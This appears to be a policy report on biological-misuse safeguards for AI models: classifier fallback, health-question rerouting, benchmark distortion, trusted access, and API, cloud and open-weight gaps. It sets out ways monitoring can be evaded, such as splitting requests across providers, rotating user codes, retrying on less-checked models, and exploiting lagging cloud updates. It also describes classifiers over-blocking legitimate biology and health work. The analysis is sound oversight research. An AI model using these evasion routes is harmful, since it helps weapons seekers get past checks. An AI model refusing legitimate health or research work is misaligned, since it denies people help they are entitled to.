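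A company can also let its strongest model answer and have a monitor block only the most hazardous content, which is a looser version of OpenAI's system. The main argument for this is that most people asking about toxicology or molecular design are doing legitimate research, some of which could save lives. Fallback gives all of them a weaker model because a few people might misuse a stronger one.

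Monitoring probably works better against novices than against experts. A novice is likely to need many answers over a long period, which gives reviewers time to notice. An expert may need only a few very good ones, and banning the account afterwards doesn't undo the help. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. Fable 5's broad classifiers are mainly a response to attackers like these, so fallback is the better choice against them, provided Opus 5 is much worse at long research projects.

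Reviewers also need records to find attacks spread across many conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic required all traffic, including business customers' traffic, to be stored for 30 days. The rule applied only to Mythos-class models, so it may not have covered a business customer's later questions once a fallback had moved the conversation to Opus. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system is ready that stores the records in infrastructure the customer controls.

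## Requests rerouted by mistake, and access for biologists

A classifier that flags almost all biology will also flag questions people ask about their own health. In the four days after Fable 5's launch, its classifier sent nearly half of a set of 500 health questions to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August 2026 and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, but did not publish how many hazardous requests the new version misses. Professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic and OpenAI offer them trusted access instead, which makes the safeguards depend on who the user is.

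### Health questions in the first four days

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) took the questions for *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* from HealthSearchQA, a public set of 3,173 health questions of the kind people type into search engines. They used the first 500 in alphabetical order because they had to enter each question by hand and Fable 5 was available only from 9 to 12 June, before Anthropic suspended it. They entered each question once, in a new chat on Claude's website with the default settings.

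The researchers counted a fallback when a notice appeared on the screen before any answer text. Two of them independently coded all 500 responses and agreed on 474, and a third settled the rest. They separately counted answers that Fable 5 began but a safety interruption cut off.

Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions to Opus 4.8, or 48.6% (margin of error 44.2% to 53.0%). It began answering the other 257, but the safeguards stopped 21 of those answers partway. Fable 5 answered the remaining 236 questions, or 47.2%, in full.

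The rate varied widely. The table groups the questions by medical field, showing some of the highest and lowest rates, and then groups the same questions by type.

| Questions about | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% |
| Ears, nose, throat and eyes | 9 of 33 | 27.3% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% |
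| *By type:* prognosis or severity | 101 of 160 | 63.1% |
| Definition | 137 of 276 | 49.6% |
| Diagnosis | 1 of 34 | 2.9% |
| Treatment | 0 of 21 | 0% |

Questions containing certain words almost always fell back to Opus 4.8: all 10 with "spread", 21 of 22 with "survive" and 27 of 30 with "cancer". Fable 5 answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" but not "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" It also answered whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the same question about low blood pressure went to Opus.

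The classifier seems to have been reacting to vocabulary, but the study can't establish that. Questions about treatment rarely name a disease as questions about survival do, so wording and subject vary together. The preprint, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, had concluded that fallback tracked disease vocabulary and framing "rather than unsafe intent". The published paper rightly drops that claim and concludes only that fallback was associated with the topic, the type of question and the vocabulary. Isolating the effect of wording would require rephrasing the same question many times and submitting each version more than once, because the result can change between attempts.

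A rate of 48.6% is compatible with Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, because that figure covered all users. If each session held one question and nothing else caused a fallback, questions like these could make up about a tenth of all sessions (5 ÷ 48.6) before the overall fallback rate passed 5%.

The researchers also gave the 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, fast Google model, which declined 95 (19%). It answered 218 of the 243 questions that Fable 5 had rerouted, but declined 70 of the 257 that Fable 5 had not. So Gemini mostly declined different questions from the ones Fable 5 rerouted. The two rates aren't comparable, because Gemini's users got a refusal and Fable 5's users were sent to another model.

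The study's biggest limit is that nobody recorded how Opus 4.8 responded to the 243 questions. It probably answered most of them decently, so 48.6% is not a refusal rate. Adiniaev and colleagues worried more about the 21 interrupted answers, since medical information that stops mid-sentence may be missing a qualification that would have followed. Nobody independently checked that the questions were harmless either, though it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from the examples in the paper.

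Taking questions in alphabetical order skewed the sample towards prognosis, because the first word of a question often determines its type. When the researchers reweighted the results to match the full set, they got 48.8% by question type and 47.5% by medical field, so the skew barely affects the headline figure. The measurement covers only four days in June, and Anthropic has changed the safeguards twice since then. The researchers recommend that audits of medical chatbots report fallback rates at every release. At present, a company could double the rate on ordinary health questions without anyone outside the company noticing.

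### The August retuning

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology on purpose. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. At launch, the classifier had a wide *safety margin*, meaning content that is very likely harmless but is blocked in case the classifier is wrong. According to Adiniaev and colleagues, Anthropic had described this margin as larger than at any previous launch.

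To shrink the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. People should now get Fable 5's own answer when they ask about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

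In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The fall in *all* fallbacks was much smaller on some products than on others, according to figures that Noqta (2026), a technology site, reported by product. The figures look inconsistent with 85% until one allows for fallbacks that have nothing to do with biology, such as those for cybersecurity. If the update changed only biology fallbacks, and cut them by 85% everywhere, then:

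fall in all fallbacks = (biology's earlier share of fallbacks) × 85%

Dividing each reported fall by 0.85 gives the share that biology must have had before the update.

| Product | Reported fall in all fallbacks | Biology's implied share before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat app | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, for programming | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform, the API | 7% | 8% |

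These shares are plausible, because people ask about their health in a chat app, whereas programmers are more likely to set off the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic had also made those classifiers stricter in July. It acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which would have lowered biology's share in Claude Code. The shares are only rough, because 85% is an overall figure and the fall may have differed between products. But even if the update had removed every biology fallback in the chat app, biology must have caused at least 67% of the fallbacks there.

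The most important omission is that Anthropic published no figure for missed hazardous requests, before or after the change. A classifier that blocks almost all biology also blocks nearly all hazardous biology, so a narrower one can catch few additional hazardous requests but could miss many more. If the old version missed 1 hazardous request in 100 and the new one misses 5, five times as many would reach Fable 5, while honest users would still see the improvement Anthropic announced. Retraining may have made the classifier good enough to avoid this, and Anthropic says the new version is better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use requests. But "generally" reacting to dangerous content could mean 99% of the time or 90%. OpenAI, by contrast, published recall figures for its biology monitors.

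Anthropic also didn't give the number of fallbacks before and after the retuning, or the share of the remaining ones that are mistakes. It charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and explains that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That suggests the retuning worked, though a researcher whose harmless request sets off the classifier now pays for both the blocked request and Opus's answer.

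The retuning helped professional biologists much less. Anthropic still reroutes a broad range of dual-use work, including drug design, and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Noqta had reported a much narrower range, saying that only requests on topics such as synthesis routes and making pathogens more dangerous would still be rerouted.

### Test scores that belong to two models

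Fallback also made Fable 5's performance hard to measure. Independent evaluators publish a model's score on a fixed set of problems, assuming that the named model answered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this assumption was often false for Fable 5.

In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged problems, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log that evaluators had to know to search. Through the API, evaluators got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a wrong answer or let Opus 4.8 try. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions, and included those answers in a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

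| Test | Score with Opus 4.8 filling in | Other score |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, general ability | 75.14% | 74.92%, counting refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56%, counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | 22.0% | 22.8%, only tasks Fable 5 did alone |

The choice barely mattered on the general index, but it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The difference of about 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the score published under Fable 5's name.

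Agents' Last Exam reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate on the second group was only 17.6%. It's unclear how much of the drop came from using the weaker model, because the classifiers picked out science tasks, which may have been harder. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, but combining the two groups in that proportion would give an overall pass rate of 21.0% rather than 22.0%. They may have counted some refusals differently.

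The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day storage rule would have left its secret questions on Anthropic's systems.

The most useful score depends on the reader. Someone choosing a product needs the blended score, because it reflects the performance they will get. A scientist in a flagged field needs the score with refusals counted as failures, at least if they use the API without a fallback. Biosecurity specialists need to know the model's ability with the safeguards off, which outsiders couldn't measure because Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available. SecureBio finds that ability is still rising across successive models, even with refusals counted against them. But its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on its biology tests because they refuse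 risky tasks. A policymaker who mistook those lower scores for lower ability would think the danger was shrinking.

Anthropic now reports some of the difference itself. On a test of scientific research, it lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, its newest pair of models, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable 5.2's safeguards. On a protein design test, it gives only a Mythos 5.2 score, 85.1%, and compares it with 82.6% for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". Ordinary subscribers can't use Mythos 5.2 or that version of Opus 5.5.

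Laboratories have the same difficulty as evaluators. If a research group repeats a June analysis in September, a different model may do part of the work. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, which seems a sensible minimum for work they intend to publish.

### What biologists objected to

Complaints started almost immediately. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. He wrote that nearly every Claude Code session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message, even when it was "Hello". The classifiers also read files and stored memory, so something other than the greeting may have set them off, though that explanation is little help to someone who works on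 infectious disease every day.

Some of the frustration came from the contrast with Anthropic's advertising. In the biodefence newsletter *Five Things*, mattsbiodefense (2026) repeated the company's claim of a tenfold speed-up in protein design, then complained that the safeguards ruled out any question about biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

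An anonymous biologist made the most sweeping criticism in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, and fears that such claims invite heavy regulation, which would slow the discovery of new treatments for decades. If every future model had to carry Fable 5's launch safeguards, students couldn't ask about their coursework, and a person might have all their questions refused because of a past interest in biology.

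The August update dealt with much of the complaint about coursework and health, but it did not settle the argument over whether evidence supports the restriction. No published planning trial compares Mythos 5 with the fallback model, so a biologist can reasonably doubt that the restriction prevents anything.

Anthropic replies that helping one capable attacker could be catastrophic, which is worse than delaying a vaccine researcher by mistake. It calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and says it is committed to giving researchers access to its best models. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters the company is "always balancing these things". Anthropic has its own biology laboratory and plans to run drug programmes, so it is entering drug development while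 restricting a tool that other drug developers would like to have. That is a reason to want the evidence published, although it doesn't make Anthropic's safety argument wrong.

Anthropic's offers to scientists have sometimes fit poorly with its restrictions. In August it opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Its earlier research credits had gone mostly to the biological sciences, but biologists and chemists on the new plan get only Opus-class models.

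### Safeguards that depend on the user

A classifier can detect a request to grow a live virus, but it can't determine whether a vaccine laboratory sent it. Trusted access adds the user's identity as a third basis for safeguards, alongside the model that answers and the content of the request. The company checks who the user is, and the same model then answers the same request more fully for some customers than for others.

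Anthropic's access scheme for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has several. It links the first, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, to the safeguards it introduced with ChatGPT agent. A newer tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its general-purpose models. In April 2026 OpenAI also launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

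| Programme | Who can qualify | What it loosens | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals; vetted organisations for Mythos | Biology safeguards on Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models | 30-day storage of Mythos traffic by default |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Allows more detail on dual-use biology | Blocks on weaponization and other acute risks; usage policies; monitoring |
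| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | Opens general-purpose models to legitimate biology work | Approved uses only; duties to supervise staff and report misuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Approved institutions; US university laboratories through a separate plan | Opens OpenAI's most capable biology model | Safety and compliance requirements |

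OpenAI states the limit more clearly than Anthropic does. Its Special Access Program changes what is allowed within dual-use biology but keeps the ban on weaponization for everyone. Anthropic describes its safeguards for verified users as "refined" and more permissive for biology-related work, so researchers can't be sure what will still be blocked until they try it. But Anthropic's programme covers three lines of models, so a laboratory that uses a cheaper Sonnet model for routine work and Mythos for hard problems can get looser safeguards on both.

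Access for biologists has opened slowly. Anthropic's programme was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month, it announced biology access developed with the US government and said scientists could enrol soon. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. For now, they generally have to accept 30-day data storage, which could matter to a drug company with unpatented molecules, because the temporary exception for Mythos 5.2 covers only eligible cybersecurity customers.

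OpenAI asks more of the institution, considering an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. It concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Organisations in the newer tier agree to terms on supervising the people who use it. The measures OpenAI lists are channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund.

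Those duties address the main weakness of identity checks, which is that a real biologist at a real institution can still be dangerous. CBS News reported that the accounts Anthropic blocked in September 2026 for work that could support biological weapons belonged to scientists. A state weapons programme also employs qualified people and can give them a plausible affiliation. Verification makes it much harder for a novice to pose as a vaccine researcher, but it does less to stop experts, who worried Anthropic most when it launched Fable 5. A company therefore still needs to scan verified users' requests and keep enough of their history to notice when their work departs from the research it approved.

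Access programs can shut out honest people who lack the right employer. OpenAI's Special Access Program goes through an account representative, so a scientist at a small institution with no contract can't readily apply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is limited to university laboratories in the United States and doesn't include the API. Governments may open other routes. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind is looking to give the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its most capable Gemini models.

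Trusted access also raises the attackers' share of the requests left outside it. Suppose a product gets 10,000 dual-use biology requests, 10 of them from attackers. If 8,000 of the legitimate requests move to a verified programme, the attackers' share of the remainder rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A company could then justify stricter safeguards for the general public, since each block would be more likely to stop an attacker and fewer researchers would be inconvenienced. Those who still were would mostly be students, independent scientists and people at unapproved institutions.

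## APIs and cloud platforms: who checks when other companies build the product

Many people use these models through products that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic built. The developer pays for access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and can combine models from several companies behind its own router. Each model company then sees only the requests that go to its own models. The developer may also buy access through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which puts a third company between the user and the model's maker.

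Suppose a study app divides its users' questions evenly among models from three companies, and one user asks 30 worrying questions about growing viruses in a month. If each company reviews a user after 15 such questions, none will review this user, because each has seen only 10. Only the developer can see all 30, and few developers of study apps employ a biosecurity specialist.

Sending model companies the same code for a given user helps a little. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that routes developers' requests to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The developer can attach an anonymous code for each user, and Vercel forwards it to whichever company answers, even when a request moves from one company's model to another's. A company that detects misuse can then act against that user instead of the whole app. The companies could in principle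 use the codes to match their records, but Vercel doesn't describe them doing so.

### OpenAI's checks on developers and their users

GPT-5 was the first release that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and sold through its API. OpenAI acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether the person trying to extract dangerous information is the developer or a user acting without the developer's knowledge. It introduced a *safety_identifier* field, in which developers can put a code for each user. If OpenAI saw repeated harmful requests, it would recommend that the developer use the field, and it could withdraw access from a developer who declined.

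Once a developer used the codes, OpenAI could hold back answers to a flagged user until its monitor had checked them, or reject all of that user's future requests. It could also stop an answer partway through. It looked for developers who seemed to be working around the safeguards, and it could ask for payment or identity information before giving access. OpenAI described these measures for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not for gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model in the API.

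By November 2026 the arrangement was much the same, but the penalties were more specific. OpenAI recommends the codes to developers but does not require them. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Developers have a strong reason to use the codes, because without them one bad user could make the whole product lose access.

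The codes work best against a dishonest user of an honest developer's app. A dishonest developer can put a new code on every request, and a blocked user can return under a new account unless the developer prevents it. OpenAI cannot currently unblock a code, so mistakes are hard to correct. A biology student blocked by mistake would need a new code from the developer, as would an attacker trying to get around a block.

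It is also unclear how far a block extends. OpenAI writes in one place that a blocked user loses all access to its models, and in another that the user gets an error on future GPT-5 requests. If the block covers only GPT-5, a developer's router could send the same person's next question to an older model. OpenAI keeps many models available in the API for longer than in ChatGPT. In November 2026, it still listed GPT-4.1 nano, o3 and GPT-5 nano, all from 2025, among the models for which developers can choose where their data is stored.

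Safeguards have also differed among current models. In June 2026, OpenAI described extra biology and cybersecurity checks on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in the API and in Codex. If an account had recently sent many risky requests, OpenAI could temporarily check every request from that account to those two models, whatever the subject. While a check was running, Codex could offer the user a retry on Luna, which didn't have the extra checks.

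OpenAI noted that Luna was less capable and that its other safeguards still applied. Anthropic's reasoning about fallback is similar, but OpenAI's retry let someone with a hazardous request avoid a check before it finished. By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer named models or mentioned the retry, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference remains.

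### Looking for patterns without keeping the data

Some business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the models' answers. OpenAI still screened these customers' traffic for hazardous biology when it launched GPT-5. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks judged each interaction separately. Such checks can stop a dangerous answer but can't detect the weeks of probing that OpenAI expects from a serious attacker.

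OpenAI's solution is *Private Safety Processing*, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's storage rule for its strongest models. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers who set up their own storage.

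OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It can then keep requests that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. It promises customers written notice in advance, which is fair but would warn any who are dishonest. For ordinary API customers, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. That is long enough to reveal an attempt lasting a few weeks, but not one spread over several months unless OpenAI has a reason to keep the logs longer.

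None of this solves the study app's problem, since OpenAI can look for patterns only in the traffic it handles.

### How Fable 5 refuses and retries

A developer who uses Fable 5 through the API has to plan for refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as biology or cybersecurity. Software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal, and the user may see an empty reply.

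Retrying on another model is optional. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that there was no account-wide setting at launch, so developers had to ask for the retry on every request. If a developer left it out of the requests sent by a "regenerate" button, people who pressed the button could get a refusal to a question the app would otherwise have answered. Opus 4.8 was then the only built-in retry model. Developers can now let Anthropic choose a model based on the category, or name up to three from a list that Anthropic permits. They can also write their own retry code, and Anthropic's list does not stop that code from sending the request to another company's model.

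A retry can combine text from two models in one answer. Many apps stream answers, showing the text as the model writes it. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text so far, and the built-in retry has the weaker fallback model continue from it. If the app waits for the complete answer, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. Waiting is safer for hazardous biology, because a classifier may need to process part of an answer before it detects the danger.

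After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Fable 5's broad classifiers presumably don't screen those requests, but the fallback model's classifiers do. Apps that divide a task among several copies of Fable 5 get a separate fallback decision for each copy, so one can fall back while the others continue.

By November 2026, Anthropic listed classifiers that can decline requests on Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A year earlier, Haiku 4.5 had only the baseline safeguards. But Anthropic still sets safeguards separately for each model and each category, so Haiku 5.5 may block far fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, or none.

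### Who pays for a blocked request

In June, Anthropic did not charge developers for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September, it was charging for blocked biology requests through the API as well as in its own apps. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer pays for the input and the text already written, plus any retry.

Anthropic reduces the price of the retry with a credit. Reusing conversation text that a model has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal input price, but a different model has to process and store the text again, at 1.25 to 2 times the normal price. The credit refunds the difference. If the stored part of a conversation would cost $1 at the normal price, the credit cuts the retry's charge for it from at least $1.25 to $0.10. Haiku 5.5 refusals don't earn the credit.

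The charge will hardly deter a state weapons programme, and it makes honest developers pay for false alarms and for their users' attempts at misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found in June that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Under the later billing rules, the developer of a biology app with that refusal rate would have paid for both a refusal and a retry on almost every question. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier, at least on its own platforms.

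### One model on several clouds

Anthropic updated its own apps and API on 6 August 2026. On 23 October, 78 days later, its help page still described the narrower classifier as not yet available on cloud platforms. Those platforms were at least 11 weeks behind unless the page was out of date, in which case the delay may have been shorter. The page gave no date for the cloud update.

Developers also got different retry features depending on where they bought Fable 5.

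| Where the developer buys Fable 5 | Built-in retry, June 2026 | Built-in retry, November 2026 | August classifier update, as listed on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Yes | Yes | Done |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes | Not listed | To follow |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | Not listed | To follow |
| Google Cloud | No | Only in the version Anthropic manages | To follow |
| Microsoft Foundry | No | Not listed | To follow |

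These differences also affect testers. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's testing tool ignored the retry setting on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, so the same test could produce an answer on Anthropic's API and a refusal on a cloud platform. Developers on any platform can still add a retry with Anthropic's software development kits.

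A late update of this kind mostly hurts honest users, because the old classifier blocked more. On Claude's website in June, nearly half of a set of ordinary health questions went to Opus 4.8. If the classifier behaved the same way on Bedrock, a health chatbot running on Fable 5 there would have refused those questions unless the company that built it had added a retry. A delay would be more dangerous if Anthropic were tightening a classifier to fix a newly discovered weakness, because attackers could move to whichever cloud got the new version last.

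Some differences between platforms have narrowed. According to AWS's *Anthropic*, in June Bedrock did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model started work. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes charges that depend on the category, and Anthropic now applies the same billing rules on every platform. AWS also warns that refusals are much more common with Fable 5.1 than with earlier Claude models, and advises customers to treat them as a normal response.

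### Filters that work across models

A cloud that hosts many companies' models could apply a content-scoped safeguard by checking all their traffic for hazardous biology. Microsoft already has filters that work across models, and it applies them by default to all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, which turns speech into text. It also applies default filters to models from its wider catalogue when customers use them through its *serverless* API, which doesn't require customers to manage their own servers. A router could switch between these models without taking a request outside the default filters.

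But the filters are designed for other kinds of harm. Microsoft sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. The default policies for OpenAI models also cover copyrighted material and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. Hazardous biology has no category of its own. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* describes violence in terms of language about physical actions intended to hurt or injure. A violence filter might catch someone who openly asks how to kill people with a disease, but it would probably miss detailed instructions for growing a virus, which read like any other laboratory procedure.

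Microsoft also runs its own abuse detection on the OpenAI models it hosts. That could help with persistent misuse, but it does not replace a monitor that can distinguish vaccine research from weapons work.

Customers have some control over the filters. In July 2025, Microsoft described all the default safety policies for its OpenAI models as configurable. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails also lets customers set up filters for their own applications. Such filters can protect an honest developer from its users, but they are much less effective against a dishonest developer who can weaken them.

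A developer could fill the biology gap on its own. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a preview feature that lets customers train a filter on their own categories. To cover biological weapons, a developer would need good examples of both hazardous and harmless biology. Most developers have neither biosecurity experts to ask nor a model like the one Anthropic used to generate its examples. They also have little reason to pay for the work unless a law or contract requires it. A cloud provider or model company could do the work once for thousands of customers.

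### Models on a user's own machine

All these checks require a company between the user and the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no outside company receives the requests. There is no account to ban, and no classifier reads the requests unless the user chooses to run one. The model's refusal training comes with the weights, but the user can weaken that training by retraining the model.

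Microsoft offered both kinds of access in the same month. In *What's new in Azure AI Foundry*, Brady (2025) announced that customers had to register before using GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud. The same update introduced gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, with support for Foundry Local, Microsoft's software for running models on a user's own device.

Developers can put an open-weight model behind a router alongside paid ones. If the study app replaced one of its three suppliers with an open-weight model on its own servers, a third of the app's questions would no longer reach any model company. A cloud platform that hosts an open-weight model can still scan the traffic, but it can't stop a developer from downloading the weights and running the model elsewhere.

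This limits what either design can achieve, and it matters most when a company is deciding whether to scan a weak model. If a cheap hosted model is no better at dangerous biology than one anyone can download, scanning it withholds little from an attacker who knows about the alternative. Scanning can still catch attackers who use the hosted model for convenience, and give reviewers evidence of their intent. As open-weight models improve, they will match more hosted models, and scanning those hosted models will mainly help detect attackers rather than deny them information.

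## What company policies and laws attach safeguards to

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise stronger biological safeguards for AI whose abilities reach a stated level. Laws in the European Union, California and New York apply mainly to models that took very large amounts of computing power to train. If a router sends a biology question to a smaller model, most of these policies and laws don't require the company to check the question. The main exception is the policy of xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which ties a biological filter to the subject of the request.

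### Thresholds based on what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability as one of three areas that could lead to severe harm. Its central rule, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), is that "Covered systems that reach high capability must have safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. A "system" could be a whole product, including its router, but the test for High capability applies to a single model. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the model must be able to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also applied the rule model by model in GPT-5, naming only gpt-5-thinking as High.

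Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) applies its process for developing and reviewing safeguards to "models reaching" either of two capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the higher level, the *critical capability level*, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the lower level, the *tracked capability level*, if that help creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

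Anthropic's policy used to work in a similar way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, defines its thresholds in terms of "AI systems" and separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For weapons of known types, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. The plan doesn't specify which of its models must have these protections.

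All three companies measure uplift against a fixed point in the past, at least for some thresholds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for new types of weapon is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a cheap model's measured uplift doesn't shrink just because free models have improved. As cheap models get better, they should therefore start crossing thresholds written for much larger models.

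Rivals' models can affect how much protection a company adds. Google's framework lets the company consider whether similar models are already available with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release may add little risk. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases high-risk AI. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report that contains it.

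### Below the threshold

OpenAI's current framework has no tier below High for weaker models. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk in April 2025 to concentrate on "high" and "critical". It can still voluntarily monitor models below High, as it did with o3.

Google, by contrast, added the tracked level in April 2026, which brings less capable models into the process than the critical level alone would. Google considers the risk from a model below both levels acceptable because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to a serious attack.

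Google may never fully assess some small models. It defines frontier models as those whose general abilities are near or above those of its other models. For models behind the frontier, it "may" run a shorter assessment to check whether they need the full one. It also treats different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from one large training run. A fast version of a model that reached a critical level could therefore count as that model and need safeguards, while a separately trained fast model would not. It is unclear how Google would classify a small model trained partly on a larger model's answers.

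Google can also protect weaker models. The framework states that its safeguards are "not exclusive to" models that could pose a severe risk, and Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies some of them before models reach critical levels. This describes Google's practice, and a future product could depart from it without breaking the framework.

Anthropic's policy does more about weaker models, mainly by requiring disclosure. Every three to six months, the company must publish a *Risk Report* that covers all its publicly available models and describes the safeguards on each, although it can discuss similar models together. If it leaves the classifiers off a cheap model, the report should show that. But Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at launch only if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so a new cheap model could be on sale for months before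 a Risk Report covers it.

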